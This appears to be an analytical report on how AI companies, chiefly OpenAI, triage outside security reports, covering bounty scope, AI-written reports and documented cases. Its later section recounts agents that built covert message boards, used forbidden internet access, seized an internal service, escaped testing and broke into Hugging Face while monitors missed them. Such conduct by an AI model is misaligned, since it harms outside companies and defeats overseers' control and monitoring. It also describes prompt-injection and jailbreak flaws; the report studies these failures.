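| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, and a policy may cover AI without mentioning it. The company behind the coding tool Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI. Companies also may not follow their written policies. About 65% of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the others, but the study did not measure actual response times.

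*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), a poster from the same team for a 2026 security conference, presents the same sample and headline figures. It therefore can't confirm the earlier survey's findings or show how policies changed after August 2025. At least one important policy changed in March 2026, when OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with workload

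If a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes Claude give dangerous advice every time and sends it to Anthropic's public bounty program, a triager can close the report in a minute because the rules exclude jailbreaks. The finding may be serious, but the triager would reject the report even with no other work to do.

The companies give reasons for such rules. OpenAI says model safety problems have no direct fix. Google's rules, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, excluded jailbreaks partly because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and partly because "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". Other companies in the study regarded some odd answers as normal for a language model, or wanted proof of a measurable security impact.

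These arguments are strongest for trivial cases, such as tricking a chatbot into swearing. They are weaker for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the victims would be outside the user's session. OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to recognise this, since they pay for some jailbreaks in restricted programmes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the $25,000 reward for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI ran a biology bounty on GPT-5.6.

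Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part in OpenAI's biology bounty or Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Secrecy can keep a dangerous technique from spreading, but outsiders then have a harder time judging how the companies handle these reports.

The rules exclude many of the problems that the public hears about most. Piao and colleagues examined 319 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% and misinformation another 15%, but the companies' policies concentrated on technical flaws such as data access and model theft. The real proportions may differ, because visible problems get more news coverage and companies can fix technical flaws quietly. Still, a large share of complaints about AI products would probably fall outside the scope of a security bounty.

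Reporting options for behavioural flaws have improved. Goldman (2025) wrote in *AI security risks are in the spotlight* that there was no way to report a model's unexpected behaviour and no public database of such flaws. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now covers some of these flaws, and may pay for others case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. The programme still doesn't clearly cover flaws without a known fix.

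### The rise in reports written with AI

AI has made it easier both to write a convincing report and to find a real flaw, so triage teams get more useless reports and more useful ones.

The best figures from a large AI developer are Microsoft's, although they cover all its software and come second-hand, from a conference talk that Ellis attended. Reports had increased tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and engineers needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem didn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%.

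The work has increased greatly despite the lower percentage. If 24% of 10,000 reports a month have nothing to fix and each takes an hour, engineers spend 2,400 hours a month on them, which is full-time work for about 15 people. When Microsoft received about 1,000 reports a month, even a 42% share would have meant only 420 hours. The remaining 76% of today's reports need repairs or other action, which usually takes longer.

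TechRadar reported that Microsoft also went from patching 79 flaws in March 2026 to 966 in September, after it began using Anthropic's Mythos to look for them. The company's own searches may account for much of the increase, so the patch counts don't measure how well it handles outside reports. They do show that a rich company can expand its repair work quickly.

Google attributed the October pause to the volume of AI-generated reports. It said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were invalid, but it gave no count. This is evidence of overload at a major AI developer, although the programme covers open-source software rather than Gemini.

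There is much less data for OpenAI and Anthropic. The monthly rate of reports that OpenAI rewarded roughly doubled, but its count doesn't include false reports. Anthropic's rules require a working demonstration of every flaw and allow staff to close unproven reports written by AI as "Not Applicable". The company presumably receives such reports often enough to need a rule.

HackerOne, which has broader data from its many customers, said that submissions had grown by 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026, while the share that proved exploitable stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, 25 of them exploitable, there would now be 176, 44 of them exploitable. Someone would also have to review the other 132. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that volume had reached another record by the third quarter of 2026, but that the ratio of useful to useless reports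 was improving.

Reports about AI products have grown especially fast. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security that valid ones rose by 222% and that the number of programmes covering AI products doubled in two years (*What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026). She expects rewards for routine, medium-severity flaws to fall as AI makes them easier to find. Lower rewards might discourage valid reports as well as careless ones.

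HackerOne (2026) found that its customers resolved critical flaws 61% faster than two years earlier, yet their backlog of valid, unresolved findings had grown by 131%. HackerOne sells services for managing such backlogs, so it benefits when customers worry about them. The increase is consistent with the queue model, which predicts a growing backlog when arrivals grow faster than capacity. But these customers are companies of every kind, and we can't tell from these figures how any AI developer performs.

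### Evidence from open-source projects

Open-source projects provide the most vivid accounts, partly because their maintainers discuss their work in public. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), published in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer describes triaging 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written with AI. A much lower volume was too much for the security team of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, which received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, according to the project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The project then required reporters to have a minimum HackerOne score based on their earlier reports, and later told newcomers without a score to make contact through Slack.

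The developers of curl, a data transfer tool, went further and announced in January 2026 that they were ending their HackerOne bounty. Ellis accepts such restrictions as a stopgap but thinks they are the wrong long-term solution, because a real flaw is dangerous no matter who found it or how.

These projects show how AI-written reports can overwhelm a small team, but they don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has been overwhelmed. Thirty reports in a month could exhaust a few volunteers. A company that spends billions on computing power can hire people to triage reports, pay a platform to sort them, or use its own models. If reports sent to such a company still go unanswered, lack of money is a less convincing excuse than it is for curl.

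### Duplicates and the 90-day delay

Researchers customarily give a company up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues AI has undermined this custom. In April 2026, he told an online store about a flaw that let customers get goods for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Similar AI tools can lead many people to the same flaw in any company's software, including an AI developer's.

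Duplicate reports take time to match and close, but a team that closes them as worthless may miss the best sign that a repair is urgent. Anand reasoned that if ten honest people had already found the store's flaw, others had probably found it and kept quiet.

The 90-day delay also relies on attackers needing time to build an exploit after a patch comes out. Anand compared the code of the web framework React before and after a patch and, with a language model's help, built a working exploit in 30 minutes. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days. Other people independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

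Overload can also break embargoes. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, with a 90-day limit. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams" and that trying to manage so many reports in private had led to more accidental leaks. He considered making some reports public immediately so that more people could help, but colleagues objected that attackers may not have found the same flaws yet, because finding them with AI still takes time and money. He decided to keep using embargoes where necessary.

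Data on actual attacks support only part of Anand's case. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 and found that attackers exploited them an average of three days after publication (Help Net Security, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). But AI had an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 followed. Its head of intelligence said AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation.

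The danger after a patch is smaller for a service such as ChatGPT's website than for software that users install. OpenAI can repair its own servers without waiting for customers to update, and attackers can't compare the old code with the new. Coding tools that run on customers' computers have the same problem as React, because attackers can compare the two versions and target customers who haven't updated.

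### Telling overload, narrow scope and poor routing apart

A refusal caused by narrow scope is the easiest to recognise. The company cites a published rule, often responds quickly, and would refuse the report no matter when it arrived. An observer can look up the rule and check whether the company gave other researchers the same answer.

When routing is poor, the response depends on where the researcher sends the report. If a report gets no answer at one address but gets a reply within days at another, the second team evidently had time to read it. A report that keeps moving between a safety programme and a security programme also suggests confusion about who owns the problem.

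An overloaded team takes longer to handle reports, even those that are in scope and reached the right people. As in the queue examples, this delay should affect many unrelated reports around launches or when more reports arrive. The relevant wait ends when a person asks a specific question or gives a verdict, since an acknowledgement may be automatic.

Suppose researchers pool their records of 20 in-scope reports to one company, half sent around launches and half in quiet weeks. If the typical wait for a verdict is 20 days around launches and five in quiet weeks, overload is a likely explanation. If waits are the same in both periods except for six reports that first went to the wrong address, misrouting is the better explanation. The researchers would need to compare reports of similar severity and separate the wait for a verdict from the wait for a repair, because some flaws are hard to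 fix.

Public records are a poor substitute for such a log. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers, which identify entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to flaws on its own servers. A flaw in ChatGPT's servers could therefore be reported and fixed without leaving an entry that outsiders could count.

The causes can also overlap, because overloaded teams often respond by accepting fewer reports. In March 2026, Node.js turned away a newcomer under an entry rule it had introduced because it had too many reports. Comparing old and new versions of a policy can reveal such an overlap, particularly when the company explains the change, as Google did in October.

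## Reports that were ignored, delayed or refused

In a New York Times article of 29 September 2026, reprinted by DT Next, two groups of security researchers who had found serious flaws at OpenAI said the company had initially disregarded them. One group, Hacktron, received an angry message, but its report led to a repair within a day. The other, the Objective-See Foundation, made no progress until one of its researchers contacted people he knew at OpenAI.

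### Hacktron's report

*Hacking OpenAI*, by Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron (2026), gives Hacktron's own timeline. On the morning of Saturday 25 July (UTC), the researchers reported a flaw through OpenAI's bounty page on Bugcrowd. It would have let an attacker take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who logged in to OpenAI's community forum, and possibly reach the email, Slack messages or code that the person had connected to it.

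That afternoon the researchers entered employees' accounts and proposed their harmless code change. They added this proof to the report, alerted friends at OpenAI on X, and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49. Discourse, which makes the forum's software, replied on Sunday to a separate report, had its own fix ready on Monday and published a security notice on Tuesday.

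In a Slack channel he shared with the researchers, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's weaknesses. "We just felt like they were angry at us," Pedhapati told the Times. Stuckey later apologised. In their post, Pedhapati and his colleagues thanked OpenAI for its attention to detail and fast resolution, so their complaint is about how OpenAI treated them, not how long the fix took.

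OpenAI had some grounds for objecting. On 1 September, 38 days after the report, it paid Hacktron $6,500 for the flaw in OpenAI's own login system, and noted that its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing on the forum. A triager who applied the rules strictly could have closed the report as a problem with another company's software. The researchers made the danger to OpenAI hard to dismiss by entering employees' accounts, but few companies want outsiders to do that.

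The 14 hours are weak evidence of how quickly the bounty programme works, because the researchers' friends at OpenAI may have sped things up.

The relationship has since improved. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes that OpenAI announced a partnership in which Hacktron will look for flaws in OpenAI's systems, starting with connections to other companies' services.

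### The Objective-See Foundation's report

The flaw that Objective-See found in September exposed a user's chat history and would have let an attacker on a compromised device use the victim's browser sessions unnoticed. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, told the Times that his team's report sat neglected in the bug bounty program. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, mentioned it without details in its release notes, and paid $500.

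Wardle reported the problem and OpenAI fixed it within September, well inside the customary 90 days. His complaint is still reasonable, because OpenAI acted only when he went around the official channel, and most researchers don't know the company's head of security.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised, though he acknowledged a need to move faster. His statement fits Hacktron's case, but it fits Wardle's only if the response is timed from when the engineers learned of the flaw.

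Wardle said $500 was low for such a severe flaw. OpenAI has since raised its rewards, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT can now reach $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also promised to top up awards from the 30 days before the announcement. Hacktron's award is too old to qualify, and Objective-See's probably is too.

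Wardle blamed an immature security programme and did not mention OpenAI's model launches. September was an unusually busy month, with releases on the 3rd, 22nd and 29th, so if launches delay reports, one would expect to see a delay then.

### Flaws that need access to the user's computer

The response to Wardle's report may also have been slow because an attacker could use the flaw only on a device that was already compromised. Companies disagree about whether they are responsible for fixing such flaws.

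The makers of Google's Chrome browser do not treat an attack as a browser security flaw if the attacker can already run software on the user's computer, because such an attacker can do almost anything there. *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched*, a researcher's account of a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser, disputes this reasoning for Apple computers. The Mac operating system largely prevents programs from tampering with each other, and it asks the user before a program can use the microphone or other protected resources. The flaw would let a malicious program use the permissions that the user had given to Atlas. The program could, for example, listen through the microphone months after the user had allowed Atlas to use it.

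OpenAI decided not to patch the reported flaw in Atlas, which is built on the same code as Chrome. If OpenAI accepted such reports, it would also have to decide what to do about flaws inherited from Chrome. The researcher was disappointed but found the OpenAI team "extremely kind and communicative", and wrote that deciding what is in scope is "often an exercise in workload management". This is the only refusal in this section that anyone attributes to workload. The remark is a sympathetic outsider's interpretation, and it concerns running a bounty programme, not releasing models.

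An earlier dispute ended with a fix. In 2024, the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted, where other programs could read them. Moonlock's *ChatGPT for macOS allowed any malware to access your chats* reports that he disagreed with OpenAI's assessment of his report and published the problem on social media. OpenAI released an update that encrypted the chats after the news site The Verge covered the problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI hit by two big security issues this week*. Press attention evidently led OpenAI to give the problem a higher priority.

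### Reports closed too early

Some researchers got a wrong answer within days or weeks. The best-documented case is *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor. The company found that sensitive data from apps built on OpenAI's models could leak to an outsider when a developer opened the conversation logs on OpenAI's website, even if the app had blocked the attack. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the leaked data included a bank customer's passport details.

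PromptArmor reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025, supplied step-by-step instructions three days later, and answered questions on 24, 25 and 26 November. On 4 December, Bugcrowd's triagers closed the report as not applicable. PromptArmor then published its findings. On 22 January 2026, 49 days after the closure, OpenAI reopened the report and said it was working on a fix. OpenAI had never seen the original report because Bugcrowd had handled the triage.

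Bugcrowd's triagers spent 17 days on this report, asked several rounds of questions and reached the wrong conclusion. PromptArmor acknowledged that flaws of this kind are hard to classify. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 five days before the report and GPT-5.2 a week after it was closed. Launch work at OpenAI would not directly take time away from Bugcrowd's triagers, but it could have left OpenAI's staff too busy to check the triagers' decisions.

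In a similar case, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 13 November 2023 that a malicious chatbot built on ChatGPT could send a user's conversation to an outsider. OpenAI's programme closed the report as "Not Applicable" two days later, and nobody answered his two follow-up questions, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*. OpenAI introduced a partial fix after he published his findings. A backlog probably doesn't explain the rejection, since a team with a long queue would be unlikely to reject a report in two days, but it might explain the unanswered questions.

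Adam Uzonyi's case shows why some reports are hard to judge. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a ChatGPT answer that appeared to contain another person's medical records. A triager closed his first report as not reproducible, and Bugcrowd's log lists a second as a duplicate. After he sent a third, OpenAI reopened the case because a wider internal review had confirmed a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem, rated it critical and paid $2,000, but did not confirm that the records were real or belonged to another user.

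A language model can invent a detailed medical record that looks just like a leaked one. Repeating the researcher's steps may not show whether the record is real, because a leak that depends on rare conditions may not happen again. Someone has to compare the text with the company's internal records, which an outside triager normally can't see. Uzonyi recommends that no report of another person's data be closed until it has gone to a reviewer who can make this comparison.

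His proposal would take staff time, and many of the reports would be about invented text. Here, a staff shortage could lead to wrong decisions as well as slow ones. Bugcrowd's page confirms the reward and the critical rating but doesn't date the stages, so it is unclear how long the mistake lasted or whether OpenAI was preparing a launch at the time.

### Ten weeks of silence

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes the case that looks most like a neglected inbox. Tenable, a security company, had found a way for an attacker to steal personal details that ChatGPT had remembered about a user. It asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024, and an automatic reply referred it to Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. A week later, Tenable explained that it could not use Bugcrowd. OpenAI answered that the bounty programme was "the only way for us to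 assist you". The same day, an OpenAI employee told Tenable that it had been using the correct address all along.

Tenable sent the full report on 30 December. On 3 January, OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable then asked for updates six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025, and its timeline lists no reply. The flaw was still unpatched at the end of the timeline.

Misrouting delayed the report for the first week, but for the next ten weeks it was with people who could have acted on it. Overload is a plausible reason for the delay. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, while the report was unanswered, although one launch would hardly keep a team from answering an email for 72 days. Somebody may instead have forgotten about the report because it came in by email and not through the bounty platform, where open cases stay on a list.

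Tenable's *HackedGPT* later described seven flaws and attack techniques that affected ChatGPT with GPT-5, including ways to steal private information from a user's memories. This kind of theft was still possible after OpenAI had released a new major model.

### Reports that OpenAI handled quickly

The ordinary channel can also work well. On 18 October 2026, the security firm Parameter Labs told OpenAI's bounty programme that opening a link to a shared chat could expose a user's private conversations or give an attacker control of the account. OpenAI confirmed the flaw on 21 October, raised its rating to critical and finished fixing it on 26 October, eight days after the report, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку*. The firm received $5,000. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* also reports the reward and dates the fix to late October.

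OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on the day it finished this repair, so a launch does not always delay work on a critical flaw. But the case came three weeks after the Times article, and the bad publicity may have made the company more attentive.

On 20 February 2026, 13 days before it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a flaw that let attackers secretly extract data from ChatGPT conversations. The security firm Check Point had found the flaw. It was OpenAI's second major fix that week, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

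### Anthropic, Google and GitHub

Complaints about other developers mostly concern whether the developer is responsible for fixing a weakness. The Register's opinion column *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. Researchers said a flaw in its design exposed as many as 200,000 servers to complete takeover, and they repeatedly asked Anthropic to correct it at the source. Anthropic answered that the protocol worked as intended.

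The researchers argued that one correction in Anthropic's software could have protected packages with more than 150 million downloads. Without it, each tool's maintainers have to protect their own users, and researchers had already found ten high-severity or critical flaws in individual tools. Anthropic says developers who use MCP must decide what their software may run. But the company also wrote, in a reply quoted by The Register, that the design "does not represent a secure default", which seems to support the researchers' case for changing it.

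More staff would not have changed Anthropic's answer, because the company had considered the request several times and disagreed with it. The Register gives no evidence that release dates affected the decision, though a company under less pressure might be more willing to redesign a product that many others have built on.

The same column allows a rare comparison, because researchers found that attackers could hijack coding agents from three companies and steal passwords and keys. The companies responded like this:

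- Anthropic paid $100, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and added security advice to its documentation.
- Google paid $1,337.
- GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called it a known issue that its staff could not reproduce, then paid $500.

None of the three published a security advisory or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so users who had installed the tools had no official notice that they were at risk. The $500 that Wardle complained about may have been too little for the flaw, but compared with these payments, it was not unusually low for OpenAI to pay.

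### What Irregular told four developers

Companies also decide how soon to tell the public about problems that outsiders report to them. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real systems during hacking tests run by Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July.

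Anthropic announced its models' breaches on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The OpenAI and Meta cases were also public by some time in August. Google's case became public last, on 18 September, when Bloomberg reported that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then confirmed that all four cases were part of the same issue.

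OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, but the models had been told they were in a simulation. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would suggest the models had become dangerously capable, whereas one badly configured test environment suggests the companies had not supervised their supplier. Because the announcements came separately, readers could easily draw the first conclusion.

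All four developers heard from Irregular at about the same time, so the seven weeks between the first and last announcements came from differences between the companies. Launch work does not explain the order well. Anthropic announced first, six days after releasing Claude Opus 5. Google had not released a major model since February, but it was preparing Gemini 4 Argon, which came out 12 days after the company's breaches became public. Lawyers and executives usually have a say in such announcements, so the dates are little evidence of how busy the security teams were.

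About two months also passed between the tests in May and Irregular's message in late July. The developers could not have shortened that part of the delay by handling the message faster.

### The cases compared

The table covers the reports about specific flaws. Its last column gives the dates, where known, of launches around the same time, but timing alone doesn't show that a launch caused a delay.

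| Researcher and company | Reported | First human reply | Fixed | Reason given | Evidence of a link to a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, OpenAI | 13 November 2023 | Closed on 15 November | Partly, after he published | "Not Applicable" | None |
| Vieito, OpenAI | 2024 | Not stated | 2024, after press coverage | OpenAI assessed the risk differently | None |
| Tenable, OpenAI | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2024 | Not by 16 March 2025 | None | None; GPT-4.5 came out during the silence |
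| PromptArmor, OpenAI | 17 November 2025 | By 24 November | In progress on 22 January 2026 | "Not applicable"; OpenAI had not seen the report | None; closed a week before GPT-5.2 |
| Atlas researcher, OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | No | Attack needs access to the user's computer | None |
| Uzonyi, OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, date not stated | "Not reproducible" | None |
| MCP researchers, Anthropic | By April 2026 | Not stated | Not at the source | Works as intended | None |
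| Coding-agent researchers, Anthropic, Google and GitHub | By April 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic added advice to its documentation | GitHub first said it could not reproduce the problem | None |
| Hacktron, OpenAI | 25 July 2026 | 25 July | 25 July | Forum was out of scope | No delay to explain |
| Objective-See, OpenAI | September 2026 | After Wardle contacted people he knew | By 29 September | None for the delay | None; three launches that month |
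| Parameter Labs, OpenAI | 18 October 2026 | By 21 October | 26 October | No delay to explain | Fixed on the day of a launch |

Neither the researcher nor the company named release work as the cause in any of these cases. Most of the failures have a more specific explanation, such as a scope rule, a mistaken triager or a disagreement about who should fix the flaw. Overload is most likely to explain the long silence in Tenable's case, and less likely to explain the shorter wait in Objective-See's.

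### Friends and publicity

Researchers often got results by going around the normal process. Wardle wrote to Stuckey and to friends. Hacktron's researchers alerted friends a few hours after filing their report. The Atlas researcher thanked an acquaintance for a quick introduction to OpenAI's team. Rehberger, Vieito and PromptArmor each published their findings before OpenAI acted.

The quick response to Wardle's message doesn't prove that OpenAI's engineers had time to spare. OpenAI may have had enough people all along and an intake process that kept reports from reaching them. But in the queue model, an overloaded team can still answer a friend's report quickly by putting it ahead of the others, which then wait longer. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how long ordinary reports waited in the same weeks.

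How a report is handled depends on whom the researcher knows. Wardle has published research on Mac security since at least 2018, and the head of security at OpenAI answers his messages. A student who found the same flaw would probably have had to wait for a reply or publish the finding.

### How representative the cases are

Researchers are more likely to write about a bad experience than a good one. Suppose a company receives 500 valid reports and mishandles 20 of them, or 4%. If researchers publish complaints about half of those 20 and positive accounts of 2% of the other 480, readers see ten complaints and about ten positive accounts. They could easily conclude that the company mishandles half of its reports.

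By March 2026, OpenAI had rewarded 417 reports, far more than the number of public complaints. These two figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the 417 excludes refused reports.

Many of these researchers also work for companies that sell security services, and a dramatic story about OpenAI is good advertising. That gives them a reason to exaggerate how dangerous a flaw was or how badly OpenAI behaved. Dated timelines are harder to distort, and OpenAI's actions support several of the complaints. It reopened PromptArmor's and Uzonyi's reports after its triagers had closed them.

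Confidentiality rules bias the sample in the other direction. At one stage, OpenAI allowed Uzonyi to tell the public only that he had submitted a report and received an award. Researchers who obey such rules, or who give up after a refusal, make no public complaint, so their cases are not counted.

Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, comes closest to blaming competition. He told the Times that OpenAI's security seemed typical of a research lab that had grown very fast and "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Pedhapati made a related criticism, that OpenAI relied on other companies' software for critical work. Both were talking about how OpenAI built its systems, not how it handles reports. If they are right, release pressure leads to more flaws, and the security team would have more reports to handle even if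 launches never interrupted its work.

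## Warnings from inside the company that did not stop the work

Outsiders who find a flaw at an AI company first have to reach the right person, but warnings from employees can fail too. In the months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, employees complained to executives about poor monitoring, a team saw models using the internet when they should not have, and two alarms went off. The tests continued apart from a short pause in early July.

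The reason the work continued matters, because slower releases might not have helped much if a warning never reached the executives or if they underestimated the models' capabilities.

### The emails to executives

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

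The Times story is the most direct evidence that a release date overrode a warning. The reporters saw the employees' messages, so the story does not rely only on memory. But it does not quote the executives' reply or name the executives or the models. OpenAI released major models in March, April and July 2026, and the emails could be about any of them.

The two employees also said colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly every time. Drew Pusateri, the OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had internal channels for reporting safety issues. In his quoted remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the executives.

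Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. It is not known whether either man received the emails. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed the lawsuit in the article.

### What staff saw from May to July

The dates of the later warnings are better documented because OpenAI published a chronology on 26 August in its technical report on the breach and in a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

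- **Late May 2026:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up without permission. The team also saw agents on the internet when the rules forbade it.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents in it were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
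- **5 July:** A second alert followed the failure of an internal service late the previous day. Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 to 13 July:** Models under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.
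- **19 to 21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

OpenAI therefore learned roughly a week late that its agents had attacked another company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The period between 27 June and 5 July is the hardest to explain. Responders had found the message board by the end of June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know in early July that it existed, or why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the failed service as a security problem and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Agents had set up another by 8 July.

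WIRED quoted Stuckey giving the same explanation on X in August, when he wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The magazine asked OpenAI why the staff who knew had apparently not told him or other executives. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

The table shows who received each warning and why the work continued.

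| Warning | Who received it | Could they stop the work? | Why the work continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails, months before July | Top executives | Almost certainly | The release schedule, according to the employees |
| Message board and forbidden internet access, late May | An unnamed internal team | Not stated | No reason published |
| Alert of 27 June | On-call staff | They could at least advise it | They judged a stop unnecessary; OpenAI has not explained why |
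| Alert of 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Yes, and the tests paused until 7 July | Responders had closed the routes they knew about |

The emails are the only source that links a decision to the schedule. The handling of the May warning looks like a failure to pass on information, and the June decision looks like a misjudgement.

### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which is franker because it means that somebody ought to have acted. In the post, OpenAI also lists weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings among the causes of the incident.

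OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Some staff probably did not know these things in May. The team that saw the forbidden internet access may not have known whom to tell, or whether it was allowed to halt anything. OpenAI also says that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its categories of safety or security incident, so each team could have assumed that another was responsible.

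OpenAI was already using software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The software covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system in use by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time.

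That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. But OpenAI now agrees that important tests lacked monitoring, which supports the employees' earlier complaints about poor monitoring during tests. In admitting this, OpenAI did not explain why the executives left the gap open.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full account of what its staff knew and decided. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. It covers the agents' behavior between 26 June and 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May, and the managers' choices were not its subject. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs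 were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation.

OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence, and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena. An admission that staff had knowingly kept a risky test running to meet a launch date could be expensive in court. OpenAI's silence about the schedule is therefore only weak evidence that the schedule played no part.

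### Whether a launch affected the decisions in June and July

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, one day before the on-call staff let the test continue. It resumed testing on 7 July, two days before the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The launch may have influenced both decisions, though the dates alone don't prove it. People finishing a launch have less time to investigate a strange alert and more reason to want the tests running again.

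However, the model that did most of the damage had no launch date, because it was a research prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. The tests still included GPT-5.6 Sol on 11 July or later, when it was already on general sale, so the decision to release it can't have depended on those runs. They may have served research, or preparations for a later model. A general wish to move fast could still have influenced the staff, but that is a less specific explanation than a deadline.

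Responders could also have read the 27 June alert as innocent. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, so they expected its agents to behave like hackers. A burst of suspicious activity could have looked like a model interpreting its task a little too broadly. They should have been more worried that agents working on separate tasks were communicating. Jake Williams, a vice president at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked in WIRED why OpenAI had not monitored the tests closely once it had signs that agents were attacking its internal service.

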